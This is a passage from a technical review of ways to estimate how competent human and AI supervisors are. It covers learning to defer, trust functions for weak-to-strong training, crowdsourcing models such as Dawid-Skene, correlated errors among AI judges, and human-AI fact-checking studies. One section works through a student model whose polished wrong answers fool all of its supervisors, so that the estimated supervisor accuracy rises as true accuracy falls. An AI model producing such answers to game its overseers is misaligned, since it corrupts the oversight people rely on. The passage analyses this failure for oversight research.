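Here tⱼ is 1 if expert j was right and 0 otherwise, uⱼ is the estimate of that expert's competence, and λ sets how much weight the experts get. The softmax now covers only the classes. When the loss is at its minimum, the outputs are the true class probabilities and the true competences, so they need no conversion.

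The difference was large in a test with 32 simulated experts who mostly duplicated one another. Accuracy was 91.9% with the new loss, 88.0% with one-versus-all and 71.2% with the original loss. The classifier alone reached 90.8%, so adding the experts lowered accuracy with the two older losses. With 20 human answers per photograph, the new loss had a much smaller advantage, reaching 96.2% compared with 94.6–96.0% for the alternatives. That test is also weak evidence about learning an individual's strengths, because the answers assigned to one "expert" could come from different people on different photographs.

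The new loss partly gives up what Mozannar and Sontag wanted from joint training. Its classifier term does not depend on the experts, so it does not directly train the classifier to specialize in the cases they get wrong. If the classifier and the competence model are separate networks, a developer can train them one after the other, and Montreuil and colleagues found that this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. A developer who only needs to estimate a supervisor's competence can therefore leave out the classifier.

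Most guarantees in this literature concern the decision, not the estimate of competence. One of them, consistency, assumes a network that can represent any function. For more limited networks, earlier work on classification had added the requirement that if some network of the chosen type would make no mistakes, minimizing the loss must find one that makes none. Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the original and one-versus-all losses do not meet this requirement, and they proposed a loss that does. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) that this loss is also consistent, and they constructed a wider family of losses with both properties. But a loss with good guarantees about decisions can still give no usable estimate of competence. Montreuil and colleagues show that a related loss from 2025 depends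 only on the total probability of all the acceptable choices, so it can identify a good choice without learning how competent each expert is.

Costs can also change what the estimate means. The loss for several experts that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023 allows the cost of consulting an expert to combine a penalty for mistakes with a fixed fee. The competence output then estimates 1 minus the expected cost. If a mistake costs 0.9 and the fee is 0.1, the output for an expert who is right 80% of the time should be 1 − (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.72. A developer who read 0.72 as the expert's accuracy would underestimate the expert.

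### Experts who change

All these methods assume that the expert's skill stays the same after training, but people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the learning-to-defer approach to a known expert whose performance changes over time.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that keeps learning while experts come and go and their reliability changes. After each case, the system learns only whether the answer it chose was right. Under fairly strong assumptions, its total excess loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average excess loss per case therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many cases. In a test on 100,000 news stories, the specialties of three simulated experts gradually shifted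 from one pair of topics to another, and the system mostly consulted the experts on stories they got right.

This setting has limited use for supervision, partly because the system must learn whether each chosen answer was right, which amounts to auditing every case. The analysis also assumes that the sequence of inputs and expert reliabilities is fixed in advance, so it cannot react to what the system learns. This assumption fits a radiologist who gets tired, but not a student that adapts to its supervisor or an attacker who alters inputs to mislead the deferral rule.

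### From who should answer to whose label should teach

Learning to defer is about who should answer a question, and supervision is about whose label should teach the student. Both need P(expert correct | x), but they use it differently. A deferral system compares the expert with a classifier that has already learned from the ground truth. A developer training a student on a supervisor's labels usually has no such classifier for those inputs, so the threshold has to come from the costs of wrong and withheld labels, as in Chow's rule. The expert who is right 45% of the time is worth consulting if the classifier is right only 40% of the time. As a teacher, the same expert would supply more wrong labels than right ones. (If the choice is between a human rater and an AI rater, the comparison is closer to ordinary deferral.)

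Supervision also has an advantage over deferral, because a developer choosing training labels already has the labels, so the competence model can examine the supervisor's answer as well as the question. A deferral system has to decide before it sees the expert's answer, since the aim is to save the expert's time.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built such a model for the case where a small language model supervises a larger one. A *trust function* scores how likely a supervisor's label is to be correct. Theirs uses the supervisor's *hidden state*, a list of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token, or small piece of text. Earlier research had found that hidden states often carry information about whether an answer is right, even if the answer itself is wrong. The method has four steps:

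1. Have the supervisor answer a source set of questions with known answers. For each answer, record the last layer's hidden state at the final token and whether the answer is right.
2. Train a small network to predict from the hidden state whether the answer is right. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the trust score.
3. Have the supervisor answer the questions in a target set without known answers, and compute the trust score of each answer.
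4. Keep the answers with the highest scores and train the student on them.

The extra computation is small, because the supervisor computes the hidden states anyway while answering. On chess puzzles, the experimenters got an AUROC of 0.74 using the hidden state at the end of the question and 0.96 using the one at the end of the answer, so including the answer helped a great deal.

### How well trust functions rank labels

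The table gives results for three kinds of task. The last column shows what share of the labels the filter kept were correct, which is 1 minus the selective risk.

| Task | Source set | Target set | AUROC | Kept labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU | five other multiple-choice tests | 0.92 | 98% |
| Competition mathematics | MATH | Omni-MATH | 0.83 | 69% |
| Easier mathematics | GSM8K | MATH | 0.84 | 95% |
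| Chess puzzles | Lichess | other Lichess puzzles | 0.91 | 95% |

The chess supervisor, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved only 7% of the test puzzles. With a large enough pool of puzzles, the filter could still find tens of thousands of moves that were nearly all correct.

The results for the trust function trained on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, may overstate how well it would do on new tests. With one supervisor, its AUROC was between 0.997 and 1.000 on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. Trust functions trained on the same tests they were scored on did worse than the MMLU one, averaging 0.82. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this mainly to MMLU's size of about 100,000 labelled questions. Another possible explanation is that MMLU's standard training file, which is about that size, consists of questions from older tests, including ARC and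 OpenBookQA. If the experimenters used that file, the trust function may have trained on many of the questions it was later tested on. In that case, SciQ and SocialIQA are a better guide to how it would do on a new test. With a different supervisor, the AUROC on those two was 0.78 and 0.69.

In competition mathematics, the filter strongly favoured easy problems. For the smallest supervisor, 239 of the 416 answers it selected came from the easiest difficulty band, which held only 12% of the problems. About 80% of those 239 answers were right. The two hardest bands held two thirds of the problems but supplied only 51 of the selected answers, of which about 10 were right. Overall, 69% of the selected answers were right, but high trust scores were much less reliable on hard problems than on easy ones.

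### How much the filter helps the student

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then trained students on the filtered labels and compared them with students trained on the same number of true labels. They report the *recovery*, the share of the gain from true labels that a method achieves. One student with 7 billion parameters, for example, scored 65.1% on the general-knowledge tests before training and 73.8% after training on true labels. Training on labels chosen at random from the supervisor's answers raised its score to 69.3%, a recovery of 48%. Training on labels chosen by the trust function raised it to 73.7%, a recovery of 99%.

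The next table shows the recovery averaged over eight students in general knowledge, four supervisor-student pairs in competition mathematics, and eight students in chess. The "ensemble" method keeps answers that two weak supervisors agree on.

| How the labels were chosen | General knowledge | Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69% | 81% | 83% |
| Supervisor's confidence | 71% | 82% | 90% |
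| Confidence after five example questions | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Ensemble | 71% | not tested | not tested |
| Trust function | 100% | 91% | 97% |

The trust function has the best average on every task, although possible overlap with MMLU may inflate its first score. Its margin over plain confidence is 29 points in general knowledge but only 7 to 9 points on the other tasks. Giving the supervisor five example questions before measuring its confidence closed more than half of the gap in general knowledge, and this needs far fewer labelled examples than a trust function.

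Training on random labels produced high figures in chess and mathematics, even though most of those labels were wrong. In chess, untrained students score zero because they cannot reliably produce a valid move, so part of the gain comes from learning the format. In mathematics, most of the students were Qwen models, which sometimes improve even when their rewards have little to do with correctness. To rule out this effect, the experimenters trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on answers from a supervisor with 1 billion. Its score fell from 45.8% before training to 43.0% with random labels and 41.3% with the supervisor's most confident answers. When the trust function chose the labels, the score rose to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% reached with true labels.

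In some cases, students did better with filtered labels than with true ones. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of chess puzzles after training on filtered labels, and 39.9% after training on the same number of true labels. The benefit came mostly from which puzzles the filter selected, and mistakes in the "true" labels explain little of it. When the experimenters kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student still solved 43.6%. The smaller students seem to have benefited because the selected puzzles were easier, but the larger ones were not helped by labels chosen at random with the same mix of difficulty.

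Recovery is therefore a poor measure of how well a trust function estimates competence. A filter can help a student by choosing useful puzzles, even if it is poor at detecting the supervisor's errors. Recovery can also be incomplete when the filter estimates competence well. Two larger OLMo students recovered only 76–78% of the gain in chess, although 93% of their labels were right.

### What a trust function needs

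A trust function depends on labelled examples of the supervisor's work. In chess, the AUROC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The questions used for training may differ from those the function is applied to, but the form of the task apparently has to stay the same. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a trust function on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, the AUROC fell to 0.56, barely better than chance. An attempt to learn a general sense of correctness from about a million next-word predictions also failed.

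The chess-trained function was almost as well calibrated on the multiple-choice questions as the function trained on MMLU. Its average gap between score and accuracy was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6. A developer who checked only calibration after changing the task would therefore miss the failure, as with the constant estimate in the 900-input example.

The developer also has to decide how many labels to keep. In the general-knowledge and mathematics experiments, the experimenters used true labels to set this number, though not to choose the labels themselves. For a more realistic test, they took 3,000 labelled chess puzzles and looked for the lowest trust threshold at which an upper bound on the error rate stayed within 10%. For n puzzles above the threshold, with an observed error rate e, the bound was

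e + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

with δ set to 10%. The resulting threshold kept 16% of the remaining answers, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. But the search tried many thresholds without allowing for the extra chances to be lucky, so it does not come with the kind of guarantee that Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure gives. When the experimenters made that allowance for all 3,000 candidate thresholds, the lowest bound was about 15% and no threshold qualified. As they point out, a developer could choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and check it on another.

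The method also needs access to the supervisor's hidden states, which a developer has for an open model but not for a person. For human supervisors, the competence model would have to use the input and the verdict, as in learning to defer.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also let each student become the next supervisor. In chess, they started with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and trained successively larger students, up to 14 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 48.2% of puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly and 39.1% when it was trained through a similar chain without filtering. Each supervisor stayed fixed while its student trained, and the researchers had enough labelled puzzles to train new trust functions along the way.

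The questions in these experiments come from existing collections, and the supervisor writes the answers that the trust function scores. The student influences neither, and nobody searches for the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor instead judged the student's own answers, training could produce kinds of mistakes absent from the source set, and the trust function would have no labelled examples of how the supervisor handles them.

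## Can competence be estimated without knowing the right answers?

Confidence thresholds, deferral systems and trust functions all depend on cases with known answers. A developer without known answers may still have several supervisors who judged the same cases. If two supervisors work separately and keep giving the same answers, the simplest explanation is that both are usually right. Most of the research on this idea comes from crowdsourcing, in which companies pay large numbers of people online to label data.

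Suppose that three workers answer the same yes/no questions, and that the true answer is yes for half of them. Code yes as +1 and no as −1. A worker with accuracy p gives the true answer with probability p and its opposite with probability 1 − p. The vote therefore equals the truth multiplied by a factor that is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The average of this factor is

q = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

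which is 1 for a worker who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong.

If we multiply two workers' votes on the same question, the truth appears twice and cancels out, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. If the workers err independently of each other, the average product over many questions is

C₁₂ = q₁ × q₂.

Computing C₁₂ takes no correct answers, since it is just the share of questions on which the two workers agree minus the share on which they disagree. Three workers give three such products, which is enough to find the three unknowns. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, use the formula

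q₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃.

If the products are C₁₂ = 0.48, C₁₃ = 0.32 and C₂₃ = 0.24, then q₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so q₁ is 0.8 and the first worker's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives q₂ = 0.6 and q₃ = 0.4, so the second and third workers' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

The votes fit a second solution equally well. If all three values of q are negative, the products stay the same and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Bonald and Combes rule this out by assuming that the values of q have a positive sum, which means the workers are better than chance on average. Their method also requires at least three workers who do better or worse than guessing. With only two, a product of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 or from 0.98 and 0.75.

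Small samples can give impossible results. With 100 questions, the standard error of C₂₃ is about 0.1. If the developer observed 0.14 instead of 0.24, the formula would put the first worker's accuracy at 102%. The problem is much worse when workers are weak. According to Bonald and Combes's analysis, halving the q values of the most informative workers requires roughly 16 times as many questions for the same precision.

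These accuracies are averages, but combining them with the votes gives an estimate for a single verdict. Suppose the first worker says yes. If the other two agree, the votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 when the truth is yes and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 when it is no, so the verdict has a 99% chance of being right. If the other two say no, the probabilities are 0.054 and 0.056, so the first worker's verdict has only a 49% chance of being right, even though that worker is right 90% of the time.

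### The Dawid-Skene model

People often make one kind of mistake more than another, which a single accuracy per worker doesn't show. A cautious moderator may catch nearly every harmful post but also flag many harmless ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) allows for this in a model designed for medical records, where a patient's true response may be unavailable. Each worker has a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the worker might give. The entry C(t, k) is the probability that the worker answers k when the truth is t.

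The confusion matrices would be easy to estimate if we knew the true answers, and the true answers would be easy to estimate if we knew the matrices. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with a guess and alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the truth of each case from the current matrices. The probability that the true answer is t is proportional to π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …, where π(t) is the share of cases with true answer t and y₁, y₂, … are the workers' answers.
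2. Estimate the matrices from these probabilities. To find a worker's C(t, k), add up the probabilities of t over the cases where that worker answered k, and divide by their sum over all the cases that the worker answered. The new π(t) is the average probability of t.

The table shows one round for three workers and six posts. The initial guess is the share of workers who called the post harmful.

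| Post | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Initial probability of harmful | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | harmful | harmful | harmless | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 3 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 4 | harmless | harmless | harmless | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | harmless | harmless | harmful | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 6 | harmful | harmless | harmless | 0.33 | 0.22 |

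The posts' initial probabilities of being harmful add up to 3.33. The posts that worker A called harmful account for 3.00 of this, so A's estimated chance of catching a harmful post is 3.00/3.33 = 0.90. The same calculation for harmless posts gives A a 0.625 chance of recognising one. The corresponding estimates are 0.80 and 0.875 for worker B, and 0.70 and 0.75 for worker C. The new estimated share of harmful posts is 3.33/6 = 0.556.

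For post 6, the weight on "harmful" is now 0.556 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.030 and the weight on "harmless" is 0.444 × 0.375 × 0.875 × 0.75 = 0.109. The probability that the post is harmful is therefore 0.030/0.139 = 0.22. Posts 5 and 6 each had one vote out of three for "harmful", but post 5 drops further, to 0.11, because worker A called it harmless and A seems to miss only one harmful post in ten.

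The developer repeats the steps until the numbers settle. No round can make the observed votes less probable under the model, but the process may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. The sign problem also remains, because swapping "harmful" and "harmless" among the true answers fits the votes equally well. Starting from the workers' votes steers the procedure towards the version in which the majority is usually right.

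Six posts are far too few in practice. If there are L possible answers, each worker's matrix contains L(L − 1) free numbers, or 20 for five answers. Li and Yu (2014) warn in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that the full model often overfits small datasets, and they describe simpler versions with one accuracy for each true answer or one for each worker. Another remedy is to group similar workers so that the estimates for those with few answers also use data from the others. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) review this approach in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing*.

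### Adding the difficulty of the question

In the Dawid-Skene model, a worker's chance of being right depends on the true answer but is otherwise the same for every case. If some cases are harder than others, the workers' errors cluster on the hard ones and are no longer independent. Suppose three workers are always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half, for an average accuracy of 80%. The average product of two votes is 1 on easy questions and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on hard ones, or 0.52 overall. The three-worker formula then gives q = √0.52 = 0.72, which corresponds to an accuracy of 86%, so ignoring difficulty overstates each worker's accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

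Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, found signs of this in two real datasets. In one, five dentists had examined about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay, and in the other, nearly 200 online workers had judged whether one sentence implied another. For both, the fitted Dawid-Skene model predicted too many cases with a middling number of yes votes.

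Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, had earlier proposed a model called GLAD that gives each question its own level of difficulty. The probability that worker i is right on question j is

σ(αᵢ × βⱼ),

where αᵢ is the worker's ability, βⱼ is the question's ease, which is always positive, and σ is the same function as before, which turns any number into a probability. A procedure like Dawid and Skene's estimates the abilities, the ease of each question and the true answers together. Here is what the formula gives for three workers and three questions:

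| Worker's ability | Ease 2 | Ease 0.5 | Ease 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% | 51% |
| −2 | 2% | 27% | 45% |

A worker with negative ability tends to give the wrong answer, perhaps after misreading the instructions. Their answers are still informative because GLAD can learn to reverse them.

Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 workers labelling 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good workers were right on 95% of the hard images and bad workers on 54%, while everyone was right on the easy ones. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. The reported ratio of good to bad workers is 25 to 1, but it was probably the reverse, since a majority vote that included 48 good workers would almost never be wrong. On real data, 20 online workers tried to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs.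 GLAD matched expert labels on 78% of them and the majority vote on 72%. Labelling every smile social would have matched 64%.

GLAD estimates c(x) for each worker, but it can't represent some of the patterns that matter most for supervision, such as *blind spots*. A blind spot is a set of inputs on which a generally good supervisor is systematically wrong. GLAD can't represent one because its formula never gives a worker with positive ability less than a 50% chance of being right, however hard the question.

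Models from *item response theory*, which grew out of standardized testing, are more flexible. Han and colleagues use the formula

g + (1 − g) × σ(s × (a − d)),

where a is the worker's ability, d is the question's difficulty, g is the chance of getting the answer right by guessing, and s is how sharply the question separates able workers from weak ones. (Test designers call s "discrimination", but it is not the property that AUROC measures.) Each worker has one ability for cases where the truth is yes and another for cases where it is no.

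If a = 0, d = 1, s = 1 and g = 0, the worker is right only 27% of the time, so this model can represent a question that misleads most people. It is much harder to learn from votes alone that a question is misleading, because a question that most workers get wrong produces the same votes as one with the opposite answer that most get right. The model can tell the two apart only if the most capable workers disagree with the majority. Han and colleagues also restrict the model so that no worker can be worse than guessing overall. This removes the mirror-image solution, but the model then cannot describe a worker who consistently reverses the answers.

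On both datasets, the version with difficulty and sharpness but no guessing best predicted held-out ratings. This tests whether a model describes how people vote, and a model could pass while still inferring the wrong answers. *AGORA* (2026) applies item response theory to AI judges and compares the results with human ratings. On 100 random panels of judges, its combined scores correlated better with the human ratings than scores from other standard methods did. In its analysis, Dawid-Skene needed several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when both models' assumptions were true.

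### Who is good at what

GLAD uses a single ability for each worker and a single difficulty scale for questions, so it ranks workers in the same order on every question. It therefore cannot describe both a lawyer who is right on 95% of legal questions and 60% of chemistry questions and a chemist with the opposite record. To fit the lawyer's better results on legal questions, GLAD must assign the lawyer the higher ability, but then it predicts that the lawyer also does better on chemistry.

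*Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, by Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan, replaced the single ability with a list of abilities. The model multiplies each ability by a matching property of the question, adds the results and applies σ to get the chance of a correct answer. The lawyer's abilities might be 2.94 and 0.41, and the chemist's 0.41 and 2.94. If a legal question has the properties 1 and 0, the lawyer's chance is σ(2.94) = 95% and the chemist's is σ(0.41) = 60%. A chemistry question with the properties 0 and 1 reverses these chances. The properties can also be negative, so the model can represent a tricky question that moderately skilled workers get wrong more often than people who guess.

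The model does not need labels showing which questions are legal, but it now has to learn several numbers about every worker and every question, often from a handful of votes. Ruvolo and colleagues make this easier by predicting these numbers from known facts, such as a worker's questionnaire answers or measurements of an image.

In *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019) use one neural network to predict the correct label from the input, and another to estimate the probability r that a given worker is reliable on that input. The second network takes the input and the worker's identity. In the model, a reliable worker gives the correct label and an unreliable one picks a label at random, so with K possible labels the worker's accuracy is r + (1 − r)/K. As with the learning-to-defer models, the estimate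 can carry over to a new input before anyone has judged it.

Since there is no ground truth, the experimenters first train the label network on the majority vote or the output of Dawid-Skene, and train the reliability network to predict whether each worker agreed with those labels. They then refine the two networks together. If most workers make the same mistake on a recognisable type of input, the reliability network will first learn that those workers are reliable there and that a worker who got it right is not. The formula's value also can't go below 1/K, so it can't distinguish a worker who is wrong more often than chance from one who guesses.

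Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues report that the method beat earlier ones at predicting labels and at finding the least reliable workers. In these tests, though, each simulated narrow expert was always right on one class, such as questions about places, and less reliable on the others. A Dawid-Skene confusion matrix can also represent this pattern, because the area of expertise is itself one of the possible answers. A harder test would use a lawyer and a chemist who both judge whether answers are correct, because the subject of a question doesn't indicate whether an answer to it is correct.

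### Using the estimates in preference training

In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used the Dawid-Skene model to prepare human preferences for training language models. The main training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a reward model. It takes pairs of responses and directly raises the student's probability of giving the preferred one relative to the other. Huang and colleagues call their addition *reliability-guided preference optimization* (RGPO). It works as follows:

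1. Record each annotator's judgment of a pair as "first response better", "second response better" or "tie".
2. Fit a confusion matrix for each annotator, and find the most probable true answer for each pair.
3. Discard the pairs that are probably ties.
4. Give each annotator a reliability score, which is the average of the three probabilities on the diagonal of the matrix, where the answer matches the truth.
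5. Give each remaining pair a weight in training that depends on how far the annotators agree, with more reliable annotators counting for more.

In step 5, P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one of the two responses, excluding ties. The agreement is s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The weight is ½(1 + tanh(s/λ)), where λ is a setting. If λ is 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.5, so contested pairs still have substantial influence.

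The experimenters used two collections of human ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with more than 10,000 pairs each. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The baseline gave every annotator equal weight. On three measures of how often the student's responses beat those of an older GPT-4 model, RGPO did better than the baseline in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them statistically significant.

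SimPO accounts for ten of those 15 significant gains, including all of the largest. Training with SimPO on HelpSteer2 had gone badly, and the Llama model won only 6.1% of comparisons on a set of difficult prompts. RGPO raised this to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% the model had won before this training. With DPO and IPO, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.1 percentage points to a gain of 3.0.

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately in one case. A Llama model trained on MultiPref won 43.7% of comparisons on the difficult prompts with DPO and 46.6% with RGPO. With RGPO, the model won 45.4% without the agreement weights and 42.5% without the Dawid-Skene step, so most of the benefit came from Dawid-Skene. This may be partly because the Dawid-Skene step discards more pairs. It classified 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the equal-weight method. Simply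 dropping the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence gave 45.2%, about half of the gain, but did less well on the other two measures.

These results support using Dawid-Skene to clean up preference data, but they are weak evidence that the reliability scores measure competence, since the experimenters had no ground truth to compare them with. The scores also depend on things other than competence. An annotator who always knows which response is better but never declares a tie would score at most 0.67, close to the MultiPref average of 0.65. Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest scores mainly to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the experimenters treated the first ratings of all pairs as one annotator's, the second ratings as another's, and so on. The experimenters write that the scores account for difficulty, but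 the model has no term for it, so an annotator who gets mostly hard pairs will tend to look less reliable.

### What if the errors are not independent?

Workers also err together for reasons other than difficulty. For AI judges, these include overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts (*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, 2026). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

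Correlated errors can badly distort the three-worker formula's estimates. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, so that q is 0.4. The first two always give the same verdict, and the third errs independently of them. The average product of the first two judges' verdicts is then 1, and the average product of either one's verdicts with the third's is 0.16. The formula gives q₁² = 1 × 0.16/0.16 = 1, so the first two judges appear to be perfect. For the third, q₃² = 0.16 × 0.16/1 = 0.0256, which corresponds to an accuracy of 58%, so the independent judge gets the lowest score even though all three are equally accurate.

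Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about how the judges' errors depend on each other, we can't infer anything from a panel's votes about how often the true answer is yes. Whatever the pattern of votes, the judges might all be responding to something unrelated to the truth, such as the length of a text, so the true share of yes answers could be anything from 0 to 100%. Assuming that yes votes are at least as common when the true answer is yes as when it is no doesn't help, because they could still be equally common in both cases.

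Outside evidence about accuracy does help. Suppose a panel flags 40% of posts as toxic, and a separate check has shown that it flags at least 80% of toxic posts and clears at least 90% of the others. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the true share of toxic posts is then at least (0.4 + 0.9 − 1)/0.9 = 33% and at most 0.4/0.8 = 50%, however closely the judges' errors are related. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes another approach, which is to compute every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including those with correlated errors. This gives the developer a range of possibilities.

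The independence assumption also makes Dawid-Skene overconfident about individual verdicts. If 17 judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a vote of 12 to 5 would be wrong about once in 16,000 cases. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested panels of 5 to 17 AI judges on five benchmarks. The majority was wrong on 19–37% of all items, and on 9–27% of the half on which the Dawid-Skene model was most certain.

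The model's uncertainty helped predict which majority verdicts were wrong, with an average AUROC of 0.65. A simpler score based on the judges' average probability reached 0.67, and Ba and colleagues' method reached 0.70. Their method also checks whether each judge's confidence fits what the other judges' answers would predict and, where the data allow, how much the verdicts change when the answers are reordered or the instructions reworded.

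### What if the student changes the answers?

All of these models treat a worker's accuracy as fixed, either for the worker or for the worker on a given question. That was reasonable in Huang and colleagues' experiments, because people had rated a fixed set of responses before training began. If supervisors judge the student's own answers, the supervisors' accuracy can change as the student learns, as in the earlier example of the polished mistakes.

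Estimating the accuracies again on the latest answers can fail if the student's new mistakes fool all the supervisors. Suppose three supervisors all approve polished wrong answers. On every other kind of answer, each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. When polished mistakes make up 5% of the student's answers, each supervisor's true accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86%. The average product of two verdicts is 0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.658, so the three-worker formula gives an accuracy estimate of 91%.

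If training raises the share of polished mistakes to 45%, each supervisor's true accuracy falls to 0.55 × 0.9 ≈ 50%. But the supervisors agree more often because they all approve the polished mistakes, so the average product rises to 0.802 and the estimated accuracy from 91% to 95%.

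## How well do these estimates work on real oversight tasks?

A developer with both an AI rater and human raters can use competence estimates to decide which of them should judge each case. If the AI and the humans make different mistakes, the combination can be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call *complementarity*. Two large studies tested this on oversight tasks. Routing cases between people and an AI rater helped in fact-checking but added very little across a wider set of tasks that included spotting deception and unsafe actions.

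### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people and an AI rater fact-check 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to real users. They used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the ground truth. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, that they had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict of the rest. The rater's confidence was the share of those remaining runs that agreed with the majority.

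The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. The majority vote of people recruited online, with five or six votes per sentence on average, was right on 80.6%. A developer who had to choose one supervisor for every sentence would therefore choose the AI. But the people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

| Sentences | AI rater right | People right |
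|---|---|---|
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Other 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI judged about 169 of the 280 sentences correctly, and the people judged about 200 correctly. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences raises the total number of correct judgments from the AI's 1,682 to about 1,712 out of 1,918, or 89.3%.

Sending the low-confidence sentences to people works because the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on them, while the people's fell by only 11. If the people had found those sentences as hard as the AI did, sending them would have lowered overall accuracy.

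The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences. It made the other 125 with enough confidence that no person would have checked them. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the result slightly overstates the gain, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

### Help and practice change the rater

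Jain and colleagues then tried to make people better at the low-confidence cases. They divided raters into ten groups, one that worked unaided and nine that saw different parts of the AI rater's output. Unaided individuals were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. The only group that did significantly better, at 73.3%, saw the AI's search results and selected quotes but not its reasoning or verdict.

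When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from 61.5% without help. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts reached up to 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

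In a follow-up with more votes per sentence, the majority vote of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Routing those sentences to them raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the follow-up. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the original. Routing to these more practised people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence. Practice could account for about half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, though the rounds also differed in the number of votes per sentence. Showing the practised raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

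A person's competence on a case therefore depends on how much practice they have had and what they see alongside the question. A developer using learning to defer here would need to re-estimate that competence whenever the raters' experience or the information on their screens changed.

### What a perfect router could gain
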